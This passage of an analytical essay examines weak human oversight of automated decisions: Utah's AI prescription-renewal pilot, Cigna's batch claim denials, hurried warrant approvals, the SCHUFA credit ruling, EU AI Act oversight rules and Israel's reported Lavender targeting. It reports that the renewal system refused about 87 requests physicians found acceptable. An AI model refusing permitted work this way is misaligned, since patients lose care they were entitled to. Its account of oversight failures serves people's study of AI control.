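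A patient who wants a renewal first proves their identity and photographs the old label or pill bottle. Doctronic's system compares the photo with pharmacy records, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent health changes. If the answers fit the clinical guidelines, it approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. If they don't, or if the information conflicts, it passes the case to a physician. The system is not allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, and it may renew only drugs on an attached list. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) puts the number of listed drugs at 192.

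The agreement reduces human review in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterward |
| Three | Everyone after that | A monthly sample of 5 to 10 percent |

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy later changed the condition for leaving phase one. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the whole pilot used to advance after 250 prescriptions, but now each group of medications advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group. The agreement had set the threshold in patients, not prescriptions. The drug list has at least nine classes, from heart drugs to mental health drugs. If those classes are the groups, physicians will review at least 2,250 renewals before the whole list reaches phase two.

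This is a big improvement. Spread evenly over 192 drugs, 250 prescriptions average fewer than two per drug, and in practice a few common blood pressure pills could have made up most of them. The system would then have begun renewing antidepressants on its own based on its record with blood pressure pills.

Even 250 renewals in each group is a modest test. A system that made a serious mistake in 1.2 percent of renewals would still have about a one in twenty chance of making none in 250. If physicians noticed only half of the serious mistakes, a system with a 2.4 percent error rate would have the same chance of appearing to make none.

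Under the agreement, every renewal goes out under the name of a licensed physician, even in the phases where no physician looks at it first. The state promises not to act against a physician whose only part in a renewal is "being the named prescriber". In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the physician keeps formal authority over the prescription and the system has the real authority. The state agreed to this arrangement openly, so it isn't a case of routine approval weakening a safeguard over time.

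### What the early results show

Doctronic's results for the first five months came out in May 2026. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and reviewing physicians agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. In the rest, the physician asked for more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. In 97 percent of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate.

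That means the system recommended renewal for 720 out of 1,000 requests. The first physician questioned about 65 of those recommendations, and about 22 remained in doubt after the second opinion. Physicians thought the system had been too cautious in about 87 of the 280 requests it didn't approve.

The 97 percent figure is less informative than the 91 percent. A second physician saw only the cases the first had questioned, so the second opinion could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If second physicians had also reviewed the renewals the first had accepted, they would probably have questioned some. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the state's medical board, offers a fairer comparison. It reports that physicians agreed with the system about as often as they agreed with each other.

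Agreement is also an approval rate, with the same weakness as Claude Code's 97 percent. A physician who approved everything unread would make the system look ready for phase two. The early figures don't suggest this was happening, because physicians questioned one renewal in eleven and objected to nearly a third of the refusals. But if agreement rises later, the rate alone won't show whether the system improved or the physicians became less attentive. Planting errors for the physicians to catch could help show which. Both physicians also judged each case on the information the system had collected, so neither could easily notice a question it had failed to ask.

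Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, given how often physicians had found it too cautious. That would help patients who were refused for no good reason, but part of the phase one record would then come from a more cautious system than the one that later acts alone.

The state's evidence on safety was limited but reassuring. *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report that Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote about three months after launch, said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the risk in its disagreements with physicians as minor to moderate at worst. An outside team that tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

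The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet, because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases. It will therefore have to make its decision about reducing human review before it knows how much the trial helps patients. The office and Doctronic had also agreed to collect less data at first than the contract described and to add the rest later.

### The medical bodies' objections

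On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live, and it strongly recommended suspending the program immediately. It argued that a renewal is a clinical decision because a physician may need to adjust the dose, check for new interactions or notice that the drug has stopped working. A patient who keeps renewing without that assessment could stay on the wrong treatment for years. Doctronic had promised in its proposal to share its results with the board, but nobody had told the board about the trial.

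The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the two directors who had signed the agreement wrote that physicians were still reviewing every renewal, so the program was operating at the normal standard of care. They said several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the office could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. Eleven of the board's 14 members had signed the letter, but they could not stop the trial. The directors reminded them that the board's role was advisory.

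The reply answers the demand for immediate suspension well. It is weaker on the board's main concern, renewals without a physician's decision, because phase one is meant to justify reducing the review that makes that phase safe.

In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, opposed any move to autonomous renewals without clear, independently validated evidence of safety. It argued that agreement rates weren't enough by themselves, because a study should also look for clinically important problems that the system misses and for worse results among particular groups of patients. It also warned of automation bias, which would make the reviewing physicians' agreement a less reliable test.

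In response to the objections, the state began an independent evaluation, formed a working group with the board and now takes new proposals to that group before approving them. It also removed two drugs from Doctronic's list. About seven months into the program, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one, so the system had not yet been allowed to renew a prescription by itself.

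Fierce Healthcare, however, reports that the company will check 10 percent of cases in phase two, while the agreement requires physicians to review every decision for the next 1,000 patients. This may be a reporter's error. If the company and the state began following the looser version without amending the agreement, the trial would exceed its written limits.

### The trial's end date

The agreement's 12 months ended on 24 October 2026. Doctronic could ask for an extension until 30 days before that date, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* calls for such a request by the end of the eleventh month, with a justification and a report on safety and benefits. In late October, the office's published answers still listed the pilot's term as October 2025 to October 2026. The office wrote there that any continuation was a decision it "has to make rather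 than an automatic renewal", but did not say whether it had made one. The pilot's status since then is uncertain.

The original law allowed a single 12-month extension. Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), in force since 6 May, allows two, so a trial can now last three years instead of two. Doctronic's agreement still mentions only one extension, so a second would probably require amending it. Changes like this can turn a temporary arrangement into a long one, but legislators voted for this change, and each extension still needs its own decision.

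Extensions alone can't make the arrangement permanent. The office can't rewrite the rules it sets aside, so after the last extension the legislature or the licensing agency would have to change them.

### Five points of comparison

| | Microsoft's test application | Utah's prescription trial |
|---|---|---|
| Named owner | Microsoft mentions a team but doesn't name it | Two state directors and Doctronic's chief executive |
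| Written scope | None published | Renewals only, from a published list of drugs |
| Test for expansion | None published | A set number of reviewed cases, safety measures and the office's approval |
| End date | None published | 24 October 2026, unless extended |
| If nobody acts on that date | The access stands | The permission lapses |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Microsoft, which may have had internal records it never published, whereas Utah has to make its agreements public. Only the last row is certain for Microsoft, because the application still had its access when the attackers found it.

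Utah's test for expansion is weaker than it appears in the table. The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often physicians agree with the system, but sets no minimum score. The state's newer agreements are stricter. For pilots in which AI starts a treatment, the office says physicians must agree with the system at least 95 percent of the time, and the system must never miss a condition that should have stopped it.

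### Why the default at expiry matters most

The first four points depend on somebody paying attention. An owner can leave the company, a written scope limits nothing if nobody compares it with what the system does, and an end date may be only a note in a calendar. Only the default still has an effect if everyone forgets about the trial.

Suppose a company leaves unneeded test access in place until someone removes it, and each year there is a 20 percent chance that someone does. After five years, about a third of that access will still be there. If access ends after 12 months unless someone asks to keep it, almost all of it will be gone after one year. This is true even if the manager approves every request, because nobody asks to keep an application they've forgotten. Such a rule would probably have removed the Microsoft application's access long before the attack, if the test was over.

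The default also determines who has to make the case. At Microsoft, an employee would have had to argue for removing the test application's access, whereas in Utah, Doctronic has to write a report and ask to keep its permission. If access expires too early, people soon notice and somebody can restore it, as with phone permissions that expire automatically.

But ending access by default mainly guards against neglect, and does much less when somebody wants to keep the access. Doctronic has good reason to ask for an extension. Its other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use of the system was "off the charts". Once patients rely on a service, some would struggle to get their medicine if it lapsed, and officials could extend the trial mainly to avoid that. Somebody would still have to make and sign a decision by the end date, but they could approve the renewal without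 examining the evidence, as can happen with any other approval.

Ending a legal permission also depends on people obeying or enforcing the law, whereas an expired access token makes the next request fail. When Utah's permission expires, Doctronic's software will still work, but the company would be breaking the ordinary rules if it kept using it for renewals. The company and its physicians have strong reasons to stop, and somebody would probably notice if they didn't, because pharmacists can see which renewals came from an AI system.

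At the federal level, by contrast, the same trial can continue indefinitely unless the regulator steps in. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that neither state nor federal law technically allows AI programs to handle prescriptions, and that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. Utah can waive only its own rules, so the system also depends on the FDA's decision not to act, which sets no phases or end date.

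### AI trials that grew or became permanent

Utah's program has grown quickly. In *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, Vaidya (2026) reported in October that the state had added three pilots despite the controversy, and that these could eventually provide medicines and care plans without human review. One of them goes beyond renewals and uses an app from Nolla Health to issue first prescriptions for acne (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). Physicians approve each prescription for the first 100 patients, review prescriptions afterward for the next 500, and then check only a sample. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027. The state's slides for the medical board mentioned about 40 more proposals waiting for evaluation.

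Within a year, Utah went from letting AI renew prescriptions under supervision to planning for AI that writes them. The state granted this authority deliberately. The same office negotiates every agreement, so it knows how much authority has been granted in total, and it reports to the legislature each year. Nolla's scope is also narrow, since the app can choose only from preapproved topical treatments and must turn away severe cases. Critics can still fairly object to the pace, because each pilot makes the next look like a smaller step, and Utah approved first prescriptions before the renewal pilot was known to have left phase one.

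Claude Code's auto mode also began as an optional preview and moved beyond that stage, and Anthropic announced most of the steps. The US military's Project Maven went from a trial to a permanent program.

It is unknown how often AI pilots keep or extend their access without anyone deciding that they should. Microsoft warns about agents that keep an administrator's role after a pilot, but it gives no count. Well-documented cases are a poor guide to the frequency, because trials that expand by agreement produce contracts and announcements. A trial that nobody ends produces no record until an attacker or an auditor finds it. Microsoft's test application, for example, became public knowledge only because of the attack.

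To measure how often trial access outlasts the trial, someone would need to list every pilot when it begins, with the access it receives and its planned end date, then check a year or two later what access remains. Utah publishes each pilot's signing date, term and agreement, so outsiders will be able to do this for its program. Companies rarely publish anything similar about the agents they try out internally.

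## Insurance denials, search warrants and credit scores

In its prescription agreement, Utah openly agreed to eventually let renewals go out under the name of a physician who hasn't looked at them. More often, the law expects whoever signs a decision to have examined the case. In many US states, a doctor must review a claim before a health insurer can deny it on medical grounds, and police generally need a judge's approval to search a home. But a signature doesn't show how long the person spent on the case, and regulators rarely ask.

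### Batch denials at Cigna

In 2023, ProPublica, a US investigative newsroom, and The Capitol Forum described a claims review system at Cigna, one of the country's largest health insurers. The system, which Cigna called PXDX (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), used software to check claims against a list of tests and procedures and the illnesses for which Cigna would cover each one. Cigna says the system paid claims automatically when they had the correct diagnosis code. If the diagnosis didn't match the procedure, the software marked the claim for denial and sent it to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims.

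Former employees said Cigna's medical directors didn't open the patient's file. They signed the denials electronically in batches, and one former Cigna doctor said a batch of 50 took about ten seconds. Internal documents show that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes a claim, the reviews would have taken 25,000 hours, enough to occupy more than 70 doctors full time for those two months.

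Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many of these cases each had handled. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. At the average speed, signing those denials would take about 40 hours.

Cigna had a financial reason to skip individual review, so overworked doctors don't explain this. Before PXDX, a nurse would screen a claim and a medical director would then review it, which could cost a few hundred dollars per denial, so Cigna found it less expensive to pay smaller claims. PXDX made them worth refusing. In 2014, for example, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to PXDX. It had been paying every claim for the test without review, and it estimated that the change would produce more than 17,800 denials and save about $2.4 million a year. That is roughly $135 per denial, less than an ordinary review could cost, so Cigna would probably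 have kept paying if a doctor had needed to examine each file.

If the former employees are right, Cigna's doctors were uninformed by design, unlike the overloaded boss in Aghion and Tirole's model. They still had formal authority over every denial, but the list determined the outcome. The software had no discretion, so the real authority belonged to the executives who decided what went on the list.

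Within the company, the delegation was open and deliberate. A former official who helped conceive the system said that some of these executives thought it might fall into a "legal gray zone", and that Cigna's lawyers approved it. The states that required a doctor's review had not agreed to this delegation. Commenting on a reporter's description of PXDX, Maryland's insurance regulator said that doctors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would find it difficult to comply with state law, which requires them to be objective and flexible in each case. California's rules call for a "thorough, fair and objective investigation". These laws required more than a signature, but apparently nobody outside Cigna was checking whether the company met that requirement.

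Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also said the reviews take place after treatment, so they don't prevent anyone from receiving care. It declined to give further details.

The first part of this reply doesn't contradict the former employees, because the same list can speed up both payments and denials. The last part is true, but it leaves the patient with the bill. Cigna's position that the doctors examined the claims is hard to reconcile with its own figure of 1.2 seconds. The number of denials is a little less certain. It comes from an internal spreadsheet column that former Cigna doctors said counted only denials, and Cigna didn't answer questions about the column.

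None of this shows how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong. Alan Muney, the doctor who developed PXDX, said it only identified claims that Cigna had a right to refuse, and that everyone gains when insurers don't pay for unneeded care. Some were certainly mistakes. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, and Cigna refused to pay for it, saying it was not medically necessary. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he would have needed such a test to find one. An independent reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test.

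Cigna estimated that 5 percent of people would appeal a PXDX denial. At that rate, about 15,000 of the 300,000 denials would have been reviewed again, and nobody would have learned whether the other 285,000 were correct.

### California's law on physician decisions

Patients sued Cigna over PXDX in 2023. In March 2025, a federal judge in California dismissed some claims in a proposed class action and allowed others to proceed.

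California also changed its law with SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect on 1 January 2025. It covers insurers that use AI, an algorithm or other software to judge whether care is medically necessary, including after the patient has received it. The software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may do that, and they must review and consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

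This is more specific than a duty to investigate thoroughly. A doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds, without access to the patients' histories, would clearly be violating it. But the law sets no minimum time or standard of accuracy, so a doctor who opens each file for 20 seconds might appear to comply. The law does let the state inspect the software, which could show whether the insurer gives its doctors the records they need. SB 1120 also leaves out many patients. Many large employers pay for their workers' care themselves and hire an insurer only to administer the plan, and federal law largely exempts those plans from state insurance rules.

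### Search warrants without a machine

Search warrants are a useful comparison with PXDX because a review can become a formality even when a police officer, rather than software, makes the request. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution requires "probable cause" for a warrant, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that a search will turn up evidence of a crime. The officer sets out the facts in a sworn statement called an affidavit, and a judge with no stake in the investigation decides whether they establish probable cause.

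The largest study of this process, *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025), uses records of 33,465 applications that more than 3,200 officers submitted through Utah's electronic warrant system between March 2017 and January 2020. Nearly 120 judges and magistrates reviewed the applications. The system recorded when a judge first opened each application and when the judge decided, so the researchers could exclude the time it spent in a queue.

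| Outcome | Applications | Median review time |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 29,817 | 2 min 50 s |
| Denied | 2,195 | 6 min 54 s |
| Withdrawn by the officer | 1,453 | 6 min 32 s |
| All | 33,465 | 3 min 3 s |

Judges approved 93 percent of warrant applications on first submission and 98 percent eventually, with withdrawn applications excluded from both figures. About one in ten approvals took less than a minute.

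Judges took more than twice as long to refuse a warrant as to approve one. In principle, refusing could be quicker, because one missing element is enough to refuse, while the judge has to find all of them to approve. De Figueiredo and colleagues think judges expect to approve and finish quickly unless something looks wrong. The difference in time fits a reviewer who is looking for signs of trouble, which is a real check but not the one the Constitution describes.

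Affidavits vary a lot in length, so judges who read them in full should spend longer on the long ones. But the correlation between length and review time for approved warrants was only 0.069, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. De Figueiredo told UConn Today that this suggests "a perfunctory reading" (*UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform*, 2026). The relationship was stronger once the researchers controlled for the judge, the district and the type of warrant, with every 600 extra words adding about a minute. That is roughly the speed at which people scan a text for particular words, while adults normally read nonfiction at about 240 words a minute.

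Judges who review warrants gave the researchers several innocent explanations. They said that drunk-driving warrants are nearly identical and urgent, that affidavits contain standard passages a judge can skip, and that a resubmitted application needs only a check that the officer has fixed the problem. The researchers tested each explanation by leaving out the relevant warrants or text, and the main results barely changed. They concluded that judges had skimmed or only partly read at least half of the warrants they approved.

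One affidavit supporting a no-knock night-time search contained nearly 2,700 words of dense facts. A judge approved it in 46 seconds, which would mean reading about 3,500 words a minute. Another approval took 39 seconds and produced a warrant to seize "a rose gold iPhone" with a clear case, without saying whose. The system had copied the officer's wording into the warrant, and the judge left it unchanged. The researchers think this mistake was probably harmless, but on its face the warrant allowed police to take such a phone from anyone.

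The Utah Judiciary disputes the study. In a statement quoted in KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026), it said it had pointed out inaccuracies in the data almost a year before publication and that the researchers had chosen not to correct them. Its own data show that judges spend an average of about 12 minutes per warrant.

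That average could be right without contradicting the study. Three minutes is a median, and a few very long reviews can pull an average far above it. If nine reviews take three minutes each and a tenth takes 93, the average is 12. The study's own average was nearly 23 minutes, or about nine after the researchers removed 17 reviews that had supposedly lasted more than 60 hours. In many of the long reviews, the judge presumably left the application open on the screen, so the median better reflects a typical review. The other inaccuracies are harder to assess because the statement doesn't list them.

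### What the warrant study can't show

The researchers don't know how many approvals were wrong. Finding out would require independently judging whether each affidavit established probable cause, a standard even experts find vague. It would also require the refused applications, which the state's agencies keep for a few months at most.

Judges refused about 70 of every 1,000 applications on first submission, but nobody can work out what share of the unjustified applications they caught, because the number that lacked probable cause is unknown. That number may well be small, since officers have good reason to submit applications that will succeed and the legal standard is low. The researchers also read a random sample of 231 approved warrants. Several had very thin grounds for a search, but most seemed justified. This is some evidence that only a minority of approvals are errors, though the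 sample is too small and the standard too subjective to give a reliable rate.

De Figueiredo and colleagues don't think Utah's judges were simply rubber-stamping warrant applications. Judges who never read them would have had no basis for refusing 2,195. But within a single district, some judges approved nearly everything while colleagues approved less than 80 percent. Since most judges refused at least 4 or 5 percent, the few who approved everything may have been treating the review as a formality. Judges with law degrees were less likely to approve applications than those without, and so were former prosecutors. This suggests that knowing how warrants fail makes a reviewer stricter, although the study can't establish the cause.

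The study therefore supports the fairly modest claim that human reviewers can approve requests after very little examination, even when no machine made the request and the law calls for an independent judgment. Such quick approval doesn't require electronic systems either. De Figueiredo and colleagues cite 1985 research in which observers watched 84 warrant proceedings, and the median proceeding lasted 2 minutes and 12 seconds.

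Electronic systems may still have increased the number of requests judges receive. An essay in Tech Policy Press argues that the older process took enough of an officer's time to discourage weak applications. Applications in Utah rose from about 27 a day in 2017 to 37 a day in 2019. The researchers attribute this partly to the faster process and partly to the growing amount of evidence on phones and online accounts, for which police increasingly need a warrant.

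Volume alone doesn't explain the short reviews, since spending 15 minutes on every application would have taken each judge about two hours a month on average. But the work comes in shifts, and a judge on duty also handles arrest warrants, protective orders and bail, often late at night. Judges hear only from the police, whom they will have to work with again. They seldom learn of their mistakes, partly because courts may admit evidence from an invalid warrant if the officers relied on it in good faith.

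That last rule also means a careless approval can do more harm than no review. Police who search without a warrant would often have to justify the search in court afterwards, but those who have one can usually rely on the judge's decision, even if the judge hardly read the application.

Reading more carefully also wouldn't catch a false statement. In 2020, police in Louisville, Kentucky, killed Breonna Taylor in her home while executing a search warrant. De Figueiredo and colleagues report that investigators later found officers had lied to obtain it. The judge had reportedly signed five such warrants in 12 minutes. A slower judge might have noticed that the affidavit contained little evidence for entering without knocking, but could not have known from the document alone that parts of it were false.

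The researchers advise against simply requiring judges to take longer, because a judge can leave the document open without reading it. They prefer random audits, in which a second judge reviews the same applications or judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers discuss a sample of past decisions. How often careful reviewers disagreed with the original judge would also give a rough estimate of the missing error rate.

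### When a credit score is the decision

Another approach is to stop assuming that whoever signed a decision made it. The EU's highest court did this in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that rates how likely people are to repay their debts.

A lender had refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in court papers, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and explained in broad terms how it calculates scores, but withheld the details as business secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

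The dispute concerned Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The article gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), this was the Court's first opportunity to interpret the article. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, Article 22 would not cover SCHUFA's calculation.

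In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The court relied on the German court's finding that a bank refuses a consumer's loan application in almost all cases where the score is too low. A score with this effect significantly affects the applicant, regardless of who issues the refusal.

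The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection. Someone subject to an automated decision is entitled to meaningful information about the logic behind it. If only the bank counted as the decider, the duty to provide that information would fall on the bank, which generally doesn't have it, rather than on SCHUFA, which does. Treating the score as the decision places the duty on SCHUFA.

Such scoring is then prohibited unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The Court left it to the German court, which had already expressed serious doubts, to decide whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring.

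In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the Court attached legal duties to real authority instead of formal authority. The bank has the right to approve any loan it likes, but the duties depend on how often it departs from the score, which is close to how Aghion and Tirole proposed to measure real authority.

As with any approval rate, close agreement between scores and banks' decisions doesn't prove that nobody checked, but that may not matter much under this rule. An applicant whom the score has effectively excluded needs to know how SCHUFA calculated it, whether or not a bank employee also considered the case. But the court didn't specify how heavily a bank must rely on a score for it to count as a decision. SCHUFA doesn't control how banks use its scores, so the same score could be a decision at one bank and only information at another.

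The reasoning may apply well beyond credit. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that on the day of the judgment, Hamburg's data protection authority compared credit agencies with AI systems that prepare decisions for people. An employer that interviews only the applicants a program ranks highly is in much the same position as the bank. It is less clear how the judgment applies when one company both runs the software and employs the reviewer, as Cigna did, because the Court's concern about a gap arose from having two separate companies.

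### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Laws that rely on a reviewer's signature may make things worse if that signature is often a poor safeguard. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by an algorithm, some emphasise that officials may use their own discretion, and others demand "meaningful" human oversight. Green uses "oversight" to mean a person's judgment about a particular output when the algorithm produces it, as when a judge considers a program's estimate of whether a defendant will reoffend.

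Green argues first that most research finds people can't reliably oversee algorithms. London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. US judges often overrode software recommendations to release defendants before trial, in ways that raised detention rates and widened racial gaps. Explaining an algorithm's output can increase people's trust in it even when the output is wrong. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

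The second part of Green's argument is that the promise of human oversight can make it acceptable to use a program that wouldn't be trusted alone. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges could use COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, in sentencing. The court was worried about the program's errors, so it required that judges keep their discretion and receive a written list of the program's known problems. It upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. Green calls this reasoning circular. If COMPAS never changes a sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it does, the court's worries remain. Since the court wouldn't trust the program alone, it should have asked whether to allow it at all.

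Oversight also changes who gets blamed. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the technology and the police chief blamed careless investigators. The investigators had made mistakes, but the chief also said the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green thinks the people who chose to use such a system are more responsible than those who operated it.

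He would require an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable before adopting it for important decisions, with evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not proceed without approval. He doesn't recommend letting the algorithm decide without a human.

There are good replies to Green's first point. He concedes that better design could improve oversight, for example by asking people for their own answer before showing them the algorithm's. The more recent experiments with agents' permission prompts support this, since volunteers caught far more bad requests when the prompt explained what an action would do. Green also cites a study in which child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors. And much of his evidence concerns predictions about people, which nobody can check at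 the time, whereas a doctor can check a denial against a patient's records. The independent reviewer who did this for van Terheyden reached the right answer.

Weak oversight may also be better than none. If an agency would have used the algorithm without any review, a reviewer who catches only a sixth of the errors still prevents some harm. Green's second point applies when the agency would otherwise not have used the algorithm. Which situation holds varies from case to case. The figures for the nerve test suggest that Cigna would have paid the claims if real review had been required, so signing off without real review made those denials possible. At a hospital or agency that would automate anyway, even a tired reviewer may be an improvement.

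His alternative could fail in the same way, because officials can approve a long report without reading it, just as managers approve long lists of permissions. But it calls for one careful decision about a system instead of thousands of hurried ones about its outputs, and it would leave someone clearly responsible for approving the whole arrangement.

Green warned that agencies could avoid laws restricting only "solely" automated decisions by adding a person who does nothing. The SCHUFA judgment partly addresses this problem, because the company that produces a credit score can no longer count on the lender's formal role to exempt it from such laws. But the judgment doesn't make the lender's staff any better at checking the score.

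### What Article 14 asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act gives more weight to the problem of inattentive reviewers than most of the policies Green examined. In its 2021 proposal for the law, the European Commission described human oversight as "strictly necessary" for reducing the risks of AI to safety and fundamental rights. Article 14 of the final law, adopted in 2024, applies to "high-risk" systems, including those that assess individuals' creditworthiness.

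Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system recommends decisions for a person to make
- interpret its output correctly
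- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop it safely.

When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other physical traits, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. Article 26 requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

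The duty to design for oversight partly answers Green's criticism, because it makes the provider partly responsible for whether the reviewer can do the job. If the Act covered a system like PXDX that gave doctors nothing to examine, the provider would find it hard to defend under this duty. The requirement about automation bias is weaker, because Green's evidence on training indicates that knowing about a bias doesn't remove it.

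Article 14 also sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, and doesn't explicitly require anyone to measure that share. A provider could supply a clear display, a stop button and a training course on automation bias, and still not know whether reviewers notice errors. Planting errors and publishing how many reviewers catch would be more informative, and the word "effectively" in Article 14 gives regulators some basis for asking for such tests.

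These duties don't yet apply. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but that year the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules. The Commission had proposed the delay largely because the technical standards companies would use to show compliance weren't ready. Those standards could still specify how to test whether an overseer catches mistakes.

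## Military targeting: approving what a system proposes

Nobody can reverse a mistaken air strike, whereas patients can appeal an insurer's denial and defendants can challenge a search in court. Armies also seldom explain how they approved a mistaken strike. The most serious report of people rubber-stamping an AI system's output concerns Israel's bombing of Gaza in late 2023. It relies mostly on anonymous sources, and the Israeli military denies it.

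### What +972 Magazine reported

*'Lavender'* (2024), a joint investigation by +972 Magazine and its Israeli sister outlet Local Call, draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had all served in the war and worked with AI that produced targets.

According to these officers, Lavender analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. The military had trained it on information about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to either group's military wing. Officers set a threshold, and anyone who scored above it became a potential target. At its peak, the list of potential targets contained about 37,000 people, most of them supposedly junior members.

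In earlier wars, an Israeli officer who wanted approval to kill someone at home had to cross-check evidence that the person was a senior commander. That was feasible for a few dozen people. After Hamas's attack on 7 October 2023, the military made every member of Hamas's military wing a target. It didn't have enough analysts to check tens of thousands of people this way.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and found that 90 percent had links to Hamas. The army then approved general use of the list, which until then had been only an aid. Officers no longer had to look at the underlying intelligence or find out why the software had marked someone. A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. said he spent 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day, and added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval".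 He checked only that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks.

That check could catch only one kind of mistake. B. said most of Lavender's errors arose when a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. They would all pass because they had male voices, so the check could not catch the most common error, however carefully B. listened.

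The sample was large enough to give a fair estimate of the error rate. With 300 people, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points. A 10 percent error rate on a list of 37,000 means about 3,700 people were wrongly marked. The estimate also applied only to the threshold in use when staff drew the sample. B. said that officers attacked at a lower threshold on days when targets ran out, and that a broader definition of a Hamas operative brought in police and civil defence workers. The error rate among these additions was probably higher, and the magazine mentions no second sample.

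The officers' accounts also differ on timing. One said the mass bombing of junior members lasted only a week or two, and that the military stopped mainly to save bombs. If so, much of that bombing happened before the sample check. Another said the military started tracking tens of thousands of people from Lavender's list a few weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza. So it's unclear how many people the military attacked based on a score.

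### The denial and the evidence

The military's full reply appears in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). The military called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said it was not a list of people forces could attack. It denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict who is one. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and that commanders weigh the military advantage of each strike against the expected harm to civilians. A few days later, according to UPI (2024), a military spokesman defended the use of Lavender to collect and analyse information about alleged Hamas targets.

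Some of this is compatible with the officers' account, because people can skip an examination that a directive requires. But the officers also said the army had dropped the requirement for junior targets, and the two accounts conflict on that point.

| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The military ranked people by their resemblance to known militants | A recorded lecture by a serving officer, with slides |
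| It used something called Lavender in the Gaza war | The military's own statements |
| The list reached about 37,000 people | Four anonymous officers; the military denies having such a kill list |
| A sample check found 90 percent accuracy, and the army then approved general use | Anonymous officers |
| Review took about 20 seconds | One anonymous officer |
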